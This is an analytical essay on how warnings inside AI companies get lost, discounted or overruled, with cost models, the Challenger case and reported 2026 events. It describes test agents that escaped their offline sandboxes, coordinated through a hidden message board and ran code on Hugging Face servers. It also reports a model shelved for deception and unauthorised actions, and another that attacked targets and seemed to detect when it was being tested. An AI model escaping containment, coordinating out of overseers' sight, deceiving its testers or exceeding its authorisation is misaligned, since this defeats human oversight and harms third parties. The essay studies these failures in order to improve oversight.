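Most concerns that reach a dissent channel will turn out to be minor or mistaken, and each takes time to review. Suppose a company receives 100 a year, five of them serious, and a full review takes 20 hours. Reviewing everything takes 2,000 hours. If a two-hour screen passes on 80% of the serious concerns and 10% of the others, the total falls to

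100 × 2 + (4 + 9.5) × 20 = 470 hours

The company saves three-quarters of the work but misses one serious concern in five. It could recover some of the missed concerns by letting people appeal to a reviewer who had no part in the screening. If 20 people appealed and each appeal took a full review, the total would still be only 870 hours. Judging by the NRC's ten cases a year, a formal channel also need not bring in more cases than an organisation can handle, although low use can mean either that people settle disputes informally or that they are afraid to file.

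Leaks are a harder problem. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) argues that diplomats write more candidly when they expect a message to stay inside the department, and that leaks can turn the channel into a political weapon against dissenters or senior officials. Blinken made a similar argument in 2023 when he resisted giving the Kabul cable to a congressional committee, though he eventually let its members read it. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a report about a dangerous model may contain details that would help an attacker. Companies can limit who sees those details without limiting who learns that a concern exists. If people go to journalists mainly after the official route has failed, a company that ignores its own channel probably makes leaks more likely.

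The most serious objection to dissent channels is that they can absorb dissent without changing anything. Hirschman described this happening to officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as the official dissenters, listened politely, and learned to predict and discount what they would say. The dissenters felt they had done their duty, so they did not resign. An AI company could likewise use a well-run channel to keep its critics quiet and reassure regulators.

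Results can show whether a dissent channel is working, which written policies can't. A company could publish how many concerns it received each year, how quickly it answered them, and how many led it to change a test, a safeguard or a release date. If no concerns led to changes over several years, that would be suspicious, while a high rate might mean that managers were ignoring problems until somebody used the formal route. The board could also test the channel by having an employee submit a realistic invented concern, then checking how long it took to reach the board and in what form.

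## Warnings that reached AI company leaders

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, first reported the story that September, and Business Standard also published it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

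These two employees' warning had already reached people who could act on it, so a better advice network would not have helped them. But OpenAI had several other warnings before the attack, and they failed in different ways.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The tests measured how well AI agents could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant many of the agents to work alone and offline, but some of them found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other notes in a shared software store. The dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

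| 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the message board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
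| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the software store out of action | The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed |

By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and a few days later they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers. On 20 July, OpenAI identified a link between its models and the attack.

The May observation, made about six weeks before the attack, is the clearest example of a warning that somebody failed to pass on. If the leaders had known about it on 5 July, they might have kept the tests paused. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it hasn't explained whether the team tried to report what it saw, or whether it thought the behaviour was serious. If the team regarded the message board as a curiosity, it was in the same position as Ada when she had seen one strange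 answer, and part of the failure was that nobody had recognised the danger.

The June alarm reached people who could have stopped the test but chose not to. They discounted the alarm if the evidence they had should have worried them more. But their decision may have been reasonable if they didn't know what the other team had seen in May, because a warning can look weaker than it is when nobody passed on an earlier one.

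The emails are harder to classify. A reply about the schedule may mean that the executives accepted the concern and overruled it, or that they thought the danger was too small to discuss. As Constantin reported, the company was not running its monitoring on the model that led the attack, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This supports the two employees' complaint, but it also suggests that the executives discounted the warning, since people who underestimate a model don't fully believe in the danger.

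To settle the question, an investigator would need the full emails, their dates and the executives' names. The investigator would also need to know whether the employees described a particular way the tests could go wrong, and whether the monitoring they wanted would have caught these agents. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the activity. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

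It is also unclear how far up the warning went. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. One executive may therefore have overruled the employees without telling Altman or the board.

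### Warnings from outside researchers

Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports too. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems, which could have let them read messages between employees. OpenAI initially questioned their methods, and Stuckey wrote a scornful message about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

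In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw in ChatGPT. An attacker who had already broken into someone's device could have used it to read that person's entire chat history. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for rewarding people who find flaws. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, then contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly and got it to the right engineers. The network explanation fits this case well, because the warning was good but got through by a personal connection that another researcher might not have had.

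OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. In the reply as 凤凰网 reports it, he does not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

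These reports were about ordinary software flaws, so they are only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats warnings about its models. The Times also relied partly on unnamed employees, who may have chosen the messages that best supported their case.

### Researchers whose leaders may already agree

Some Anthropic staff say that their senior colleagues already believe the warning. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 7 September 2026. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. He believed that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

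Two team leaders who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

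If Marks is right, the warning has already spread beyond junior staff, and new advisers would tell leaders little that they don't already believe. But he might have meant senior researchers more than executives. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees of leading AI companies felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which would be discounting warnings. Others feared executives would choose profits over safety, which would be overruling them.

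The fears Mills reported were about what executives will do, and they are not evidence of what executives have done. Mills's sources also did not all agree. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling these models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

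These warnings are also much broader than a report about a particular test. No experiment can yet show whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1%, so an executive who chooses the lower figure may have weighed the evidence fairly. A written estimate from each executive would at least show whether executives and their staff disagree about the size of the danger or about how to respond to it.

### The model OpenAI held back

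On 28 September 2026, the day before the Times published its story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The tests also found levels of deception that the company considered high (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In this case, the researchers' warning reached people with the power to stop the release, and they acted on it.

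Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI made the decision just before its annual event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that the company doesn't always put its schedule first.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had become better at listening in general, because circumstances had changed since the two employees sent their emails. The Hugging Face attack had brought a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and weeks of bad publicity. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. Another release that went wrong would have harmed OpenAI far more in September than in the spring.

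The form of the warning may also have mattered. The researchers could show that a particular model had failed particular tests, whereas the two employees had complained that the company wasn't looking closely enough. A complaint like that can't come with a test result, because it is about missing evidence. Two cases are too few to tell whether the timing or the form made the difference.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the newer model also does not show that the company set the right standard. It had released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month. On the day OpenAI shelved the newer one, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models had. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

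### Why a company might overrule a warning it believes

A simple rule helps explain how a company could believe a warning and still go ahead. Let p be the chance that the danger causes harm if the company doesn't delay, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of a delay that would prevent it. The company should heed the warning if

p × L > C

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model will cause a disaster, and a delay to fix it would cost $50 million. The disaster would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, so the expected loss is

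0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

This is less than the cost of the delay, so the company goes ahead. But if the disaster would cost society as a whole $10 billion, the expected loss is

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

and society would rather wait. The executives in this example have heard the warning, believed it and calculated correctly. The trouble is that other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss.

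Dividing C by L gives the probability of disaster above which each side would choose to wait, which is 5% for the company and 0.5% for society. If the true probability is between these figures, the company will overrule a warning that society would want it to heed, even if it has accurate information. Better evidence would change its decision only by showing that the probability is above 5%. Making the company pay more of the damage would lower that threshold. At a probability of 2%, the company would choose to wait if a disaster cost it more than $2.5 billion, a quarter of society's loss.

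Executives discount a warning when they give it a lower probability than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but they put it at 2%. At 10%, the company's own expected loss would be $100 million, so under the rule it would have delayed out of self-interest. In that case, a second opinion could prevent the disaster.

The better choice for society can change too. If a delay would also cost the model's users $200 million in lost benefits, its total cost would be $250 million, more than the expected loss of $200 million. Going ahead would then be better for society overall, and the people who gave the warning could be wrong that the company should delay, even if they were right about the danger.

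Competition can also make a delay less worthwhile. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model and causing the same disaster if the company waits. The delay then prevents only a fifth of the expected loss to society, or $40 million. Even a company that cared about everybody equally would release its model, since the delay costs $50 million. This is close to the reasoning that Coxon and Marks describe at Anthropic. It is a serious argument, but it depends on how likely rivals are to release such a model, and a company that wants to release its own has a reason to overestimate that likelihood.

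If the companies could all delay together, the 80% would fall and waiting would make sense again. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. A leader who accepts the argument about rivals has a good reason to support an agreement to delay together.

### The Challenger launch

Investigators have examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger far more thoroughly than any AI incident, but they still disagree about why the warning failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning.

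The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at one of NASA's centres challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overrode their engineers and recommended launching. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not hear about the engineers' objections.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for President Reagan, blamed failures in communication. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. By this account, somebody failed to pass on the warning, and the crew might have been saved if the engineers had been able to speak directly to those officials.

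The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again. Eventually they saw the damage as normal, although the original design did not allow it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found no evidence that the managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. They went ahead because, after years of official analysis, they believed the seals were safe enough.

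If Vaughan is right that the managers discounted the warning, a direct line to top officials might have achieved less than the commission thought. The officials would have heard the engineers' worries, but also sincere reassurances from experienced managers.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They pointed to damage after the coldest earlier launch, but there had been damage after a warm launch too, so the link with temperature looked doubtful. The commission later counted all the launches, including those without damage. It found damage after all three launches below 61°F and after four of the 21 at 61°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be only about 2%. Nobody showed the managers this comparison that evening, so part of the evidence for the warning went unnoticed.

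Both explanations are relevant to the Hugging Face attack. The commission's fits the May observation, which did not reach the leaders who needed it. Vaughan's might fit the June alarm, if staff had seen agents misbehave for weeks without obvious harm and had come to treat the misbehaviour as routine. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether this happened. An investigator could check by comparing staff descriptions of the agents' behaviour in May with those from June and early July.

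Challenger's nine successful flights were weak evidence that it was safe, and the whole fleet's record was only slightly stronger evidence. If every shuttle launch had carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 62% chance (0.98^24) that all 24 launches before Challenger's last would succeed.

### Why cases like these mislead

After an accident, the warnings that came before it seem more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975. He gave people a description of a little-known historical conflict, and those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than others did, even when they tried to answer as if they hadn't been told. Readers who know about the Hugging Face attack will find the May observation alarming, but the team that made that observation may have had a long list of odd behaviour to look into, most of it harmless.

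The choice of cases is also misleading. Suppose employees send a company's leaders 200 warnings in a year, and ten turn out to be right. The leaders act on eight of those ten and on 20 of the 190 wrong ones. They ignore the other 172, including two that were right.

The leaders acted on 80% of the correct warnings, and 170 of the 172 warnings they ignored were false alarms. Journalists who investigate the two accidents that follow find an ignored warning behind each. Their stories are accurate but leave out the false alarms, so readers will probably conclude that the leaders don't listen. For the same reason, the Times's story shows that OpenAI's executives ignored an important warning, but not how often they ignore correct ones.

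If executives overrule a warning about a 2% danger, no harm will follow 49 times in 50, and outsiders may never learn that they took the risk. Companies can also keep incidents secret, and employees may be afraid to talk. Published cases could therefore make leaders look worse or better than they are, and collecting more cases in the same way would not show which.

### Records that would allow a fair count

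To find out how often each of the four failures happens, a company would need to keep records of all its warnings, including the ones that came to nothing.

1. The warning itself, in the sender's words, with its date, the evidence, and an estimate of how likely the harm is and by when.
2. Everyone who received it, when, and whether they saw the original or a summary. This would show whether somebody failed to pass it on.
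3. The decision-maker's own estimate of the danger and of the cost of delay, written before the decision. A low estimate followed by a release points to discounting if the evidence was strong, while a high one points to overruling.
4. What happened afterwards, checked after a fixed period such as a year.
5. Every serious incident, including those that no one had warned about. Without these, the count would leave out dangers that nobody found.

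Someone outside the company would have to classify the cases, preferably without knowing how they turned out, because hindsight would influence which warnings seem to have deserved more weight.

Companies would need to pool their records over several years, using the same definitions, to tell whether leaders with more varied or better-connected advisers miss fewer warnings. One company's records would not be enough. If its leaders failed to act on two of ten correct warnings, their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

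Warnings that leaders heed are the hardest to evaluate, because a delay may prevent the harm that would have proved them right. OpenAI could learn more by continuing to test the shelved version of GPT-6.1 Astra in a secure setting. If the model kept deceiving its testers on new tasks, the decision to hold it back would look more justified. If the original results turned out to come from a badly designed test, the warning would count as a false alarm, and the company would know which test to fix.
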